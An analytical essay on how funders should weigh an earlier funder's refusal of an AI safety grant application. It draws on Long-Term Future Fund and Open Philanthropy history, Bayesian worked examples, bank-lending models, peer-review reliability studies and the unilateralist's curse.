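Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the fund was on course to support far fewer. By 13 September its appeal had raised enough to spend about $550,000 a month, which would cover everything in the $1m tier and about half of what the $5m tier added. Whether an applicant near the threshold was funded could therefore depend on whether the managers decided before or after the appeal.

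These statements come from an appeal for donations, so its writers had a reason to praise the projects they couldn't afford. But the rising threshold is more specific evidence than praise. The shortage wasn't confined to the LTFF. A commenter, Michael St Jules, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar for longtermist work, and that about half of its earlier grants in that area no longer met it.

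Some of the projects the LTFF narrowly rejected that autumn look good, judging by fictionalised descriptions of them. A former academic with several papers in prominent journals wanted $25,000 to study how Australia could cope after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. Another applicant asked for $50,000 to research lie detectors for language models. The LTFF had previously given this person a smaller grant, which it considered fairly successful but not one of its best grants.

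In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised applications at or just below its funding threshold. The smallest was $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs, and the largest was $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on making AI systems more predictable. The fund didn't say which of the nine it had accepted. Its decisions would be hard to guess from the descriptions, though these leave out private information such as referees' opinions.

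A refusal for lack of money is still slightly bad news about a project, because the funder preferred others. How bad depends on the funder's bar at the time. A refusal when the bar was 2.9 is much less worrying than one when it was 2.0, so a second funder should ask when the refusal happened as well as why.

### Projects that nobody judged properly

Sometimes a funder never reaches a view on a project's merits. Linch and calebp listed missing expertise among the LTFF's weaknesses. The fund accepted applications on so many subjects that sometimes none of its managers could assess an application without outside help, and in 2023 it had no technical expert in biosecurity.

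Scott Alexander had a similar problem with ACX Grants, the grant programme he runs through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In *ACX Grants Results 2024*, he told unsuccessful applicants that most of the time he hadn't had enough money. For some projects, he couldn't find the right person to confirm that the applicant was legitimate. He also passed on several AI alignment projects, which aim to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because he couldn't fully evaluate them. If one of those applicants then went to a specialist AI safety fund, the fund would have no reason to mark the project down for his refusal, because the fund would probably be the first funder able to judge it.

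Funders also turn away some applications without a full evaluation, which is known as desk rejection. In their report on the LTFF's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues gave an acceptance rate of 37.4%, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections. If both rates count the same grants, desk rejections made up about a quarter of all applications and 40% of all refusals. Some of these applications may be clearly weak, while others are outside the fund's scope. A second funder should ask which reason applied, because a desk rejection for weakness is strong evidence against a project, while one for scope is no evidence against it.

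A funder that likes a project outside its scope can refer it to someone else. Scott Alexander sent some applications to foundations or investors he thought would suit them better. The LTFF seldom made formal referrals. Bergal and colleagues reported two, worth $501,000 together, alongside 327 grants. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* lists at least two more for the eleven months to March 2024. A referral is a mildly encouraging sign of quality, since someone thought the project deserved another look. The lack of one means little because referrals are so rare.

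### When the main donor withdraws

Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes wanted to support work that their main donor wouldn't pay for. Most of their money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2024 Good Ventures announced it was leaving several small areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It wasn't ending any whole programme, but by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term.

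Good Ventures said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made this decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It said its leaders had spread their time and energy across too many strategies. It also said it was very likely leaving significant opportunities for impact unfunded, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

A second funder can therefore be fairly confident that the grantees who lost funding hadn't failed. But Good Ventures also said it wanted to concentrate on strategies where its leaders felt "more bought in". So the leaders' opinion of each field played some part, even though they weren't comparing individual projects within it.

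The announcement didn't list the areas, but grantees identified some of them. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a member of the research organisation Rethink Priorities named farmed invertebrates and wild animals, which had accounted for much of its work over the previous 18 months. The writer also believed that Rethink Priorities had lost significant funding for research on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences), but called this speculative.

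Open Philanthropy staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Open Philanthropy also said it would set a higher bar for any grant that needed Good Ventures' limited attention. The higher bar is harder for another funder to detect, because it could affect a project in a field that Good Ventures still supported.

The restrictions have since loosened. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas case by case. By July 2026 Longview, which advises large donors, was offering grants and fellowships for work on digital minds. A researcher in that field who was refused in 2024 would have had much better prospects two years later with the same proposal.

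Coefficient Giving also depends less on Good Ventures than it did. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described 2024 as the start of a major change in the organisation's direction, as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the money it directed from other donors more than doubled in 2025, to over $200m. Moskovitz is also one of the funders of Lightcone Commons' first round, in which evaluators outside Coefficient Giving rank the projects (EA Funds, 2026). An applicant whom Coefficient Giving's staff declined may therefore still receive some of his money.

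### Legal and reputational limits

Some of the grants that most excited the LTFF's outgoing lead were legally awkward, and these often took a disproportionate amount of time. Over the years, the lead started "shaping what I was willing to consider" around the practical limits of the charity that housed the fund, so those limits could affect an application long before anyone formally refused it.

Another funder might do well to look for projects that the LTFF's managers liked and declined only because of paperwork, since that kind of refusal is a good sign. However, this rests on the judgement of one manager, who was explaining a decision to leave and said that most of the LTFF's grants caused the charity no difficulty. Another charity under the same tax rules could also face the same restrictions on political work.

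Some funders face fewer restrictions on what they can fund. Lightcone Commons can support individuals, for-profit companies, organisations outside the United States and American non-profits that are allowed to lobby more than ordinary charities can. The Transformative AI Fund's scope includes grants that are awkward to process, and EA Funds says that it and the charity are trying to make these easier.

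The lead worried about the reputations of both the charity and effective altruism. A funder with no ties to either might ignore both concerns. But if a project could embarrass the whole field of AI safety, for instance by antagonising the officials it is supposed to persuade, the objection is about harm and applies whoever funds the project.

### Manifold

Manifold Markets is a website where people bet play money on future events. Its co-founder Austin Chen recalled in a comment on Linch's post that it had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied to ACX Grants. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and a programme Chen called EA Bahamas both turned it down, but Scott Alexander decided to fund it.

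Two funders refused Manifold, but others backed it. The LTFF gave it $200,000 to pay three people for four months, and Linch and calebp highlighted the grant in August 2023. According to *What happened to impact markets*, the FTX Future Fund gave $500,000 to Manifold's charitable arm in about April 2022. The charitable arm began as a side project to let users donate their winnings, but the same legal entity went on to run Manifund, which is itself a funder.

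Chen used the story to argue that the best projects often don't look especially good at the start. But the two refusals may not have been mistakes. Y Combinator looks for companies that will make money, so it could have been right to decline a project that was still worth a charitable grant. Chen doesn't say why the other programme refused.

The LTFF's praise isn't independent evidence that Manifold did well, since the fund was promoting its own grants. Linch and calebp also warned that any particular project on their list would quite probably have found money elsewhere. Chen's recollections are of refusals of a project that survived. To find out how often funders are wrong, someone would have to follow all the refused applicants in a group, including those who never found another funder.

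## How far should an earlier refusal lower a funder's estimate?

An earlier refusal should roughly halve a funder's confidence in a project it likes, if the earlier funder judged the project on its merits and the two funders are independent and equally accurate. This estimate uses invented figures, because no AI safety funder seems to have published how often its decisions are right. The closest evidence comes from science funding, where reviewers disagree so much about the same applications that many refusals should count for less.

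### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 projects apply to a large foundation, and 300 of them are good, meaning worth what they cost. The foundation approves 80% of the good projects and 20% of the poor ones. It funds 240 good projects and 140 poor ones, so 63% of its 380 grants are good. Of the 620 projects it refuses, only 60 are good, or about 10%.

All 620 then apply to a small fund that is as accurate as the foundation and makes its mistakes independently. It approves 48 of the 60 good projects and 112 of the 560 poor ones, so only 30% of its 160 grants go to good projects.

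Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to adapt. It multiplies the odds that a project is good by a likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the evidence occurs with good projects divided by the rate at which it occurs with poor ones. The ratio is 80/20, or 4, for an approval and 20/80, or 1/4, for a refusal. The odds start at 300 to 700, or 3/7.

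| Evidence about a project | Odds that it is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/7 | 30% |
| The foundation approved it | 3/7 × 4 = 12/7 | 63% |
| The foundation refused it | 3/7 × 1/4 = 3/28 | 10% |
| The foundation refused it, then the fund approved it | 3/7 × 1/4 × 4 = 3/7 | 30% |

The refusal and the approval cancel out, so the share of good projects among the fund's grants equals the base rate, the share before anyone evaluated them. If half of the original projects had been good, half of the fund's grants would be too.

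To be 63% confident in a refused project, the fund needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 instead of 4. Two independent, favourable evaluations would provide this, for example its own and an equally accurate outside expert's. The fund would then support about 61 of the 620 projects, of which 38 would be good. The extra check restores the foundation's success rate, but the fund would miss ten good projects it would otherwise have supported.

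A 30% chance of success may still justify a grant. If a good project is worth ten times its cost and a poor one achieves nothing, the average grant returns three times its cost at 30%, compared with 6.3 times at 63%. In a comment on Linch's post, Austin Chen of Manifund compared longtermist grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where one enormous success can make up for 99 failures. If he is right, a funder can accept a much lower success rate, as long as the failures do no harm beyond the wasted money.

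### Changing one assumption at a time

In each row below, one thing differs from the example above. All the figures are illustrative.

| Change | Good projects among those refused | Projects the fund approves | Share of those that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 620 | 160 | 30% |
| The foundation turned away half of the 620 for reasons unrelated to quality | 123 of 620 | 198 | 50% |
| The foundation is less accurate: it approves 60% of good projects and 40% of poor ones | 120 of 540 | 180 | 53% |
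| The foundation is stricter: it approves 40% of good projects and 5% of poor ones | 180 of 845 | 277 | 52% |
| The fund is less accurate: it approves 60% of good projects and 40% of poor ones | 60 of 620 | 260 | 14% |
| Another independent funder, as accurate as the foundation, has refused the projects too | 12 of 460 | 99 | 10% |
| The fund copies the foundation's refusal half the time | 60 of 620 | 80 | 30% |

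How far a refusal should lower the estimate depends heavily on the reason for it. If the foundation turned away half the pool because it had run out of money or didn't support that kind of work, those 310 projects are as good as any others, and 93 of them are good. The other 310 contain only 30 good projects. About 50% of the projects the fund approves are good, but the share is 63% among those the foundation never judged and 30% among those it did. The fund can tell these groups apart by asking why the foundation said no.

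The foundation's strictness matters nearly as much. In the strict version, it accepts about 16% of applications, as the LTFF did in 2020. Good projects receive 77% of its grants, but it refuses 180 of the 300 good projects, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 0.63. A refusal from a very selective funder is therefore weaker evidence than the funder's reputation might suggest.

If the small fund is worse than the foundation at judging projects, its approval can't make up for the foundation's refusal, and only 14% of its grants are good. This could easily happen to a new donor who relies on a persuasive application and doesn't ask anyone about the applicant.

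### When two funders make the same mistakes

Copying another funder's refusals makes a fund miss good projects without lowering the quality of its grants. If the fund copies the foundation half the time and judges the remaining projects itself, it approves 24 of the 60 good projects that the foundation wrongly refused, instead of 48. It also approves 56 poor projects, so 30% of its grants are good, as before. The fund would not notice the loss from its own results, because its grants would succeed just as often.

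Funders can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, for instance when they consult the same expert or share a view about which research is promising. Linch acknowledged that well-coordinated grantmakers might be more likely to make correlated errors, and thought that a network of independent funders might be less likely to overlook unusual but excellent projects.

The effect depends on which mistakes the fund shares with the foundation. Suppose the foundation refused good projects mainly because they were unconventional, and the fund dislikes unconventional projects too. The fund might approve only 40% of the 60 good projects, while approving 20% of the poor ones. It would support 24 good projects and 112 poor ones, so only 18% of its grants would go to good projects. This is worse than copying half the time, because the fund would support no more good projects and twice as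 many poor ones.

Correlated errors may also make a long list of refusals much weaker evidence than it looks. In the table, a project with two independent refusals has only a 10% chance of being good even after the fund approves it. If the second funder copied the foundation, its refusal adds no information, and the chance stays at 30%, the same as after one refusal.

### When the fund cannot see who was refused

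So far we have assumed the fund knows that the foundation refused every applicant. Now suppose the fund receives 1,000 applications, 500 from projects the foundation refused and 500 from projects the foundation never saw, and can't tell which is which. About 48 of the refused projects are good, compared with 150 of the others.

Only half of the 319 projects the fund approves are good. The fund expected 63%, the success rate it would have with ordinary applicants. That rate holds for the 190 approved projects that the foundation never saw, but only 30% of the 129 that the foundation had refused are good.

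A fund that knew about the refusals could ask only the refused applicants for stronger evidence. If it wanted every grant to have at least an even chance of being good, it could fund the 190 and decline or investigate the 129. A fund that can't tell which applicants were refused has to use the same standard for everyone. With a low standard it wastes money on refused projects, and with a high one it turns away good projects that no other funder has considered.

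The damage is small if the pool contains few refused projects. If the foundation had refused 10% of the applicants, about 61% of the fund's approvals would be good, only two percentage points lower than with no refused applicants. Bergal's estimate of a 10% overlap suggests that the problem at the LTFF in 2023 was of this size. If the foundation had refused 80% of the applicants, 39% of the fund's approvals would be good.

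Knowing about an earlier refusal improves a fund's decisions only if the fund still makes its own evaluation. A fund that doesn't know about a refusal can't copy it. In the example, a fund that judges all 620 refused projects without knowing their history approves twice as many good ones as a fund that knows the history and copies half the refusals.

### Banks that lend to one another's rejected applicants

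The closest formal model comes from banking. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, analysed a market in which banks test loan applicants. The tests are imperfect and independent, and each bank announces the interest rate it will charge applicants who pass its test. As the number of banks rises, more applicants pass at least one test, so the average borrower becomes less likely to repay.

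The worked example shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose every funder is as accurate as the foundation, and each refused project applies to one funder after another until one approves it or all of them have refused it.

| Number of funders | Good projects funded | Poor projects funded | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 2 | 288 | 252 | 53% |
| 3 | 298 | 342 | 47% |
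| 5 | 300 | 471 | 39% |

Adding a second funder supports 48 good projects that would otherwise go unfunded, but a third adds only about ten more while supporting 90 poor ones. Additional funders are useful mainly when they differ from the existing ones, for instance by knowing about different kinds of work.

Broecker also showed that if all banks charge the same interest rate, any one of them can get better borrowers by charging slightly less. Suppose two banks test the 1,000 applicants, and 380 pass each test and 220 pass both. If the banks charge the same rate and share those 220 equally, each lends to 270 people, of whom 53% are good borrowers. If one bank cuts its rate, all 380 people who pass its test borrow there, and 63% of them are good. The other bank is left with the 160 people who passed its test but failed its rival's, and only 30% of them are good.

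Economists call this the winner's curse. The expensive bank wins those borrowers only because the other bank also tested them and turned them down. It is in the same position as the small fund in the example, with the same 160 approvals.

In Broecker's model, testing is free and there is no stable outcome in which each bank settles on one interest rate. *Interbank Competition with Costly Screening* (Freixas, Hurkens and colleagues), a later paper, assumes that each additional test costs a bank more than the last. It finds that banks can then settle on the same rate as their competitors, and that they make profits even though new banks could enter the market. Each additional investigation is also harder for a small AI safety fund, because a part-time manager only has time to investigate so many applicants properly. Nobody seems to have looked for a winner's curse in grants, as Shaffer did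 in bank lending.

Grants have no interest rate, so a fund can't attract better applicants by charging less. Deciding quickly may attract them instead, though this is an inference. A fund that answers in two weeks may hear from strong applicants before other funders have judged them, while a slow one may be left with those who couldn't get money elsewhere.

A bank loses business when a good borrower goes to a rival, but a charitable fund should be pleased if the foundation pays for a good project, because the work gets done and the fund keeps its money. A fall in the average quality of the projects it funds is therefore not a problem in itself, as long as its grants are worth their cost. The 48 good projects that would otherwise go unfunded may justify funding the 112 poor ones.

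A bank couldn't survive if 70% of its loans failed, because it earns at most the agreed interest, but a grantmaker might do very well at that failure rate if a few projects had great value. However, a bank soon finds out who has repaid, while a grantmaker may never know whether a research project was useful, so it could go on overestimating its applicants for years.

### How much reviewers agree about the same application

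The example's 80% and 20% are assumptions, and studies of science funding give some idea of whether they are realistic. Most of these studies measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between applications. It is 1 if reviewers agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and had 43 reviewers score 25 real applications. The estimated reliability of their scores was zero. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

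However, the NIH had funded all 25 applications, either at the first attempt or after a revision. Reviewers might disagree about which of several strong proposals is best and still agree that all of them are better than a weak one. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee tested this in *When zero may not be zero* (2021), using a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications that covered the full range of quality. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the better-rated two-thirds or so, the usual estimate of single-reviewer reliability fell to zero. A second set of 72 biomedical applications gave much the same results.

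Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, came closer to studying refused projects. They gave 412 scientists 48 NIH proposals. Half had been funded at the first attempt, and half had been refused and then funded after revision. The scientists read the versions submitted before any revision, with invented names in place of the researchers' own. On a scale from 1 (best) to 9, NIH panels had given the proposals funded at the first attempt an average of 1.9 and the refused ones 3.9. With about 26 new reviews of each proposal, Forscher and colleagues found very few consistent differences between the proposals. Three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

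Those reviewers didn't discuss the proposals with each other, as NIH panels do, and discussion might have improved the result. The study also excluded every proposal that the NIH never funded, so its refused proposals include near misses and other respectable applications but not the weakest ones. It therefore provides good evidence about refused proposals that could be improved, but little about hopeless ones.

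*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and newest of these studies. It covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, with 89,284 of them in the main analysis. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for one reviewer and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average score. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from some reviewers consistently disagreeing more than others. Most of it depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer read it. Knowing that a funder has a harsh reviewer would therefore do little to help another funder interpret a refusal.

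The Norwegian study also has limits. The funders chose reviewers to suit the applications instead of assigning them at random, and one funder had only 12 reviewers. The study measured how much the reviewers agreed, not whether they were right.

These reliabilities can be converted into the terms of the worked example by assuming that quality and scores follow bell curves, that the top 30% by quality count as good, and that a funder approves the 38% of projects with the highest scores.

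| Reliability | Where a study found about this level | Approved projects that are good | Refused projects that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Three NIH reviewers, all applications (Erosheva and colleagues) | 62% | 10% |
| 0.5 | Average scores at two Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 58% | 13% |
| 0.2 | Three reviewers of 48 similar proposals (Forscher and colleagues) | 46% | 20% |

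The original example is therefore close to three NIH reviewers judging a full range of applications. In all three rows, if an equally reliable, independent fund then reviews the refused projects, about a third of those it approves are good. The earlier refusal lowers the fund's success rate to that level from 62% when reliability is 0.6, but from only 46% when it is 0.2.

A single person's judgement is usually closer to the bottom row than the top one. This matters for Manifund's regrantors and for any fund where one manager's opinion largely decides the outcome. A refusal by one reader should count for less than a refusal by several who read the application independently. The new funder's enthusiasm should also count for less if it comes from only one person.

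Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the study by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they could count publications and earlier grants. Two AI safety funders who judge people by their track records might often agree for the same reason, and both overlook a promising newcomer. The conversion above leaves out such shared mistakes, so it probably makes the funders look more accurate than they are.

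### Clear refusals and near misses

Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding, using a hypothetical threshold. They agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. More expertise made no difference to how often they agreed.

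When few applications pass, two reviewers will often agree on a refusal simply because they refuse most things, so their agreement doesn't have to mean that they are especially good at recognising weak work. In the strict version of the example, a second funder with the same standards would refuse 88% of the projects that the foundation refused, but would approve only 32% of those it approved. An applicant refused by several very selective funders may therefore have a decent project and ordinary luck.

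Reviewers often disagree elsewhere too. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* reports that all the reviewers' scores were within ten points of one another for 25.3% of 50,727 proposals for the European Union's Marie Curie research grants. For 12.0%, every pair of scores was further apart than that. The proposals on which reviewers fully agreed also had higher final scores, averaging 85.1 compared with 70.3. So reviewers did not always agree more about weaker proposals, at least when agreement means similar scores rather than the same decision.

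*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examines what happens to people after a narrow refusal. It compares junior scientists who just missed the funding threshold for a major NIH grant between 1990 and 2005 with those who just passed it. The two groups were alike beforehand on every measure checked, but the winners received a grant averaging $1.3m over five years.

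Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by scientists who had narrowly missed funding were "hits", meaning among the 5% most cited in their field and year. The figure for the narrow winners was 13.3%. The gap was similar in the five years after that, and the two groups published about the same number of papers per person.

These figures cover only scientists who stayed in the NIH system. A narrow refusal raised the chance of leaving it permanently by more than ten percentage points, so those who remained might have done better only because the weaker ones had left. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the narrow winners with the fewest hits until both groups had lost the same share of people. The scientists who had missed out still did better, so selection may explain part of the gap but apparently not all of it.

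This kind of survivorship matters less to a small funder than to a study of cause and effect. The fund never hears from people who gave up, so it needs to know how good the persistent ones are, whether the refusal improved them or only drove others away. On this evidence, a near miss by someone who keeps applying has a likelihood ratio close to 1, in the terms of the example, and should hardly lower a fund's estimate of that person.

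But the study measured people's later papers, not the refused projects, and citations are an imperfect measure of value. A fund also can't learn much from it about applicants who were far below the threshold. The scientists in the study resemble someone whom the LTFF narrowly declined during its 2023 funding shortage, not someone whom it declined after finding that they had faked data.

Researchers can follow what happens to papers that journals reject, because authors often post drafts before the rejection. *What does peer review know?*, by mattsclancy, describes a study by Card and DellaVigna of about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals from roughly 2004 to 2013. They counted citations for both accepted and rejected papers, and found that papers with better reviewer recommendations tended to be cited more. A rejection is therefore some evidence of lower quality, though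 part of the difference in citations may come from the extra readers a famous journal brings.

Grant studies can rarely compare the results of funded and refused projects, because most refused projects never happen. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that scores poorly predicted what grants produced, and notes that NIH success rates were often as low as about 10%. Scores may still separate the best applications from the worst, even if they can't rank the best ones.

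AI safety applications differ from all of these. Many are short proposals from newcomers in a small field, and a grantmaker may know the applicant or ask someone who does. This personal knowledge could make refusals more accurate than those in the NIH studies, but it could also lead several funders to repeat the same contact's mistake. A fund could measure its own reliability by having two managers independently score a few hundred applications. To learn how independent its judgement is from another funder's, it would also have to compare scores with that funder.

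## When can funding a refused project do harm?

Funding a refused project does harm when the project leaves the world worse off than if nobody had carried it out. The worked example of 1,000 projects left this out, because a poor project there cost only its grant. The damage from a harmful project depends on what the applicant does with the money, so an $80,000 grant can do far more than $80,000 of damage.

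Complaints about bad grants are often about waste. *Review of Past Grants*, for example, questions a $100,000 grant that EA Funds approved in July 2022 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Such a grant would do little beyond wasting money if nobody played the game, but it would do harm if many engineers played it and concluded that the problem is silly.

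### The harms that grantmakers name

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), set up by people from the LTFF, worries most about work that speeds up AI progress, which would leave less time to prepare for the risks. Suppose a researcher gets a grant to study why language models lose track of long tasks, hoping to predict when the models will behave dangerously. If the results mainly help companies build models that can work unattended for longer, the grant has paid for capabilities research. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* also names "safety-washing", which makes dangerous AI look safe and may lead to complacency. An example would be a safety certificate that any company could easily earn.

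A grantee can also do harm by handling dangerous information carelessly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which vaccine researchers accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread. In AI safety, a grantee might test whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus, and then publish the questions that worked.

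Jeff Kaufman, a commenter on Linch's post about adverse selection, gave the example of paying for outreach by someone "combative and unconvincing". If that person spends a $20,000 grant antagonising legislators' staff, the next group to ask for a meeting may not get one, even if it has a better case.

A grant can also give someone power over others. The organiser of a residential training course may control newcomers' housing, references and introductions to employers. If the organiser has a history of harassment, a grant to expand the course puts more people at risk of harassment, and some may leave the field. The ARM Fund wants to avoid funding people who might commit academic fraud or create a hostile environment for intellectual inquiry.

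A second funder can often spot capabilities research by reading the proposal closely or asking a technical expert. It is much less likely to find out from the proposal that the applicant harasses people or can't keep a secret. So an earlier funder's private knowledge is probably most useful when the danger comes from the applicant rather than the plan.

### Why the most optimistic funder decides

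A harmful project can get funded if just one funder misjudges it. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several people decide separately whether to go ahead with an initiative. Nobody knows its true value to everyone, so each person estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the chance that an error is below x. If V* is negative, the chance that a particular person mistakes the initiative for a good one is

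p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the chance that at least one of the N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Everyone in the model wants the common good, and their estimates of the initiative's value are as likely to be too low as too high. The errors don't cancel out, because one estimate above zero is enough for the initiative to go ahead. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high, and more so as the number of people grows. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person acting alone goes ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that someone goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

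Suppose a harmful project applies to five funders, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all five refuse it is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one funds it is 41%. With ten funders it would be 65%, even though each still refuses 90% of harmful projects.

If the five funders always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%. Independent funders are more likely to find good projects that others have missed, but for the same reason they are more likely to fund harmful ones.

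The danger may be smaller for grants than in the model. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder when people can undo the initiative, and a funder that pays in instalments can stop after the first. That would help with a badly run course, but not with dangerous information the grantee has already published.

### The remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could go ahead alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They compare three ways to do this.

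The first is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can take a long time and may spread the information people are worried about. People may also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

People can also adjust their own estimates without talking to anyone. Each person asks what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, and goes ahead only if it still looks good. This requires a rough idea of how many others could have acted. In one example, where true values and errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, two people should each go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1.

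The third way is to let someone else decide, even if you still think they are wrong. People can defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If they can't hold a vote, they can try to guess its result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though that person could still make mistakes. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines.

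*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines the second remedy more closely. It assumes that half of all projects are good and that all funders are equally accurate. If five funders are each right 90% of the time and only one of them likes a project, the post's formula gives a 1 in 730 chance that the project is good, so the funder who likes it should refuse it.

But if every funder reasoned like this, they would all refuse everything. Their refusals would then contain no information, and each funder would have reason to trust its own judgement again. The post's solution is for each funder to refuse some of the projects it likes at random, about half of them in this example. A real funder probably wouldn't choose at random, but it could get some of the same effect by setting a higher standard for what it funds.

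The table compares these rules for five independent funders, each with a 10% chance of misjudging any project, good or harmful. The figures are calculated from the post's assumptions.

| Rule | Chance that someone funds a harmful project | Chance that nobody funds a good project |
|---|---|---|
| Any funder that likes the project pays | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any funder that likes the project pays half the time | 23% | 5% |
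| One funder, chosen in advance, decides | 10% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting does best because it uses all five judgements, but it needs five funders to read every application. It would do much worse if the funders overlooked the same things.

The ARM Fund, like the LTFF, averages its managers' scores, so one manager's +5 is not enough to fund an application that two others score at zero. A Manifund regrantor, by contrast, can decide alone. Averaging scores within one fund also doesn't stop an applicant it declines from trying another.

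### Is a grant like a seed investment?

Austin Chen compared grants to seed investment, where one huge success pays for many failures, and contrasted this with admitting students to Harvard, where a high average matters more. Kaufman objected to the comparison because of the risk of harm. Chen himself saw two problems with it: impact is much harder to measure than a start-up's profits, and a funder with few bad grants may find it easier to raise money.

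Kaufman replied that a seed investor's loss is "pretty much capped", while a grantmaker's could be much larger. An investor who puts $50,000 into a company can lose at most that amount. Any harm the company does to other people doesn't normally reduce the investor's returns. A charitable funder is trying to help those people, so it has to count the harm.

Chen agreed that the risk was real but doubted that it deserved much weight. He thought this depended on how large and how common the best and worst outcomes were, and on how many good projects the extra checks would discourage. He gave two imaginary sets of 100 projects, in arbitrary units of value:

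- In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and 95 are worth about zero. The total is +600.
- In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each and 95 are worth about zero. The total is −1,000.

Chen thought that funding widely would work much better than trying to pick the top ten in the first case, where the best projects are much better than the worst are bad. He thought careful filtering would start to matter a lot in the second case. His intuition was that the first case holds.

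A check helps less the more very good projects it stops along with the harmful ones. The checks below are invented, and the totals are averages over many such sets of projects.

| Check | Total in the first case | Total in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | +600 | −1,000 |
| Light: stops 75% of harmful projects and 20% of very good ones | +700 | +850 |
| Strict: stops 95% of harmful projects and 70% of very good ones | +280 | +450 |
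| Useless: stops half of each | +300 | −500 |

In the first case, the strict check loses more value than it saves, as Chen suggested. The light check adds 100, so even his favourable case supports a quick look for serious problems, provided it rarely stops an excellent project. A check is worthwhile there only if it stops harmful projects at least two and a half times as often as very good ones. In the second case, even the useless check helps, because the projects do more harm than good overall, so funding fewer of them by any method reduces the damage.

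Chen's calculation assumes that no other funder has already chosen from the projects. Suppose a large foundation applies the light check to the first set and funds everything that passes. Its grants are worth +700. The refused projects include, on average, three of the four harmful ones and have a one-in-five chance of including the great success, so they are worth 200 − 300, or −100. A small fund that funded all of them would do harm, even though the original 100 projects were worth +600.

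If the foundation had applied the useless check instead, the refused projects would be worth +300, and a small fund could do a lot of good by supporting them. The comparison with seed investment therefore holds for refused projects only if the earlier funder was bad at spotting harm or refused them for other reasons.

Nobody seems to have estimated how the value of real AI safety grants is distributed, so it's unclear whether Chen's first case or his second is closer to the truth. Manifold's early refusals support Chen's worry about strict checks but don't show how bad the worst projects are.

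### When one sceptic can stop a project

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues include cases where any one person can "spoil" an initiative, such as by a veto in the United Nations Security Council. The most pessimistic person then decides the outcome, and good initiatives fail too often. If all five funders must agree, a good project goes unfunded 41% of the time (last row of the table of rules).

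If other AI safety funders treat one funder's refusal as final, that funder has a veto in practice, though not formally. This is most likely to stop unusual work, because unusual work is more likely to have at least one sceptic.

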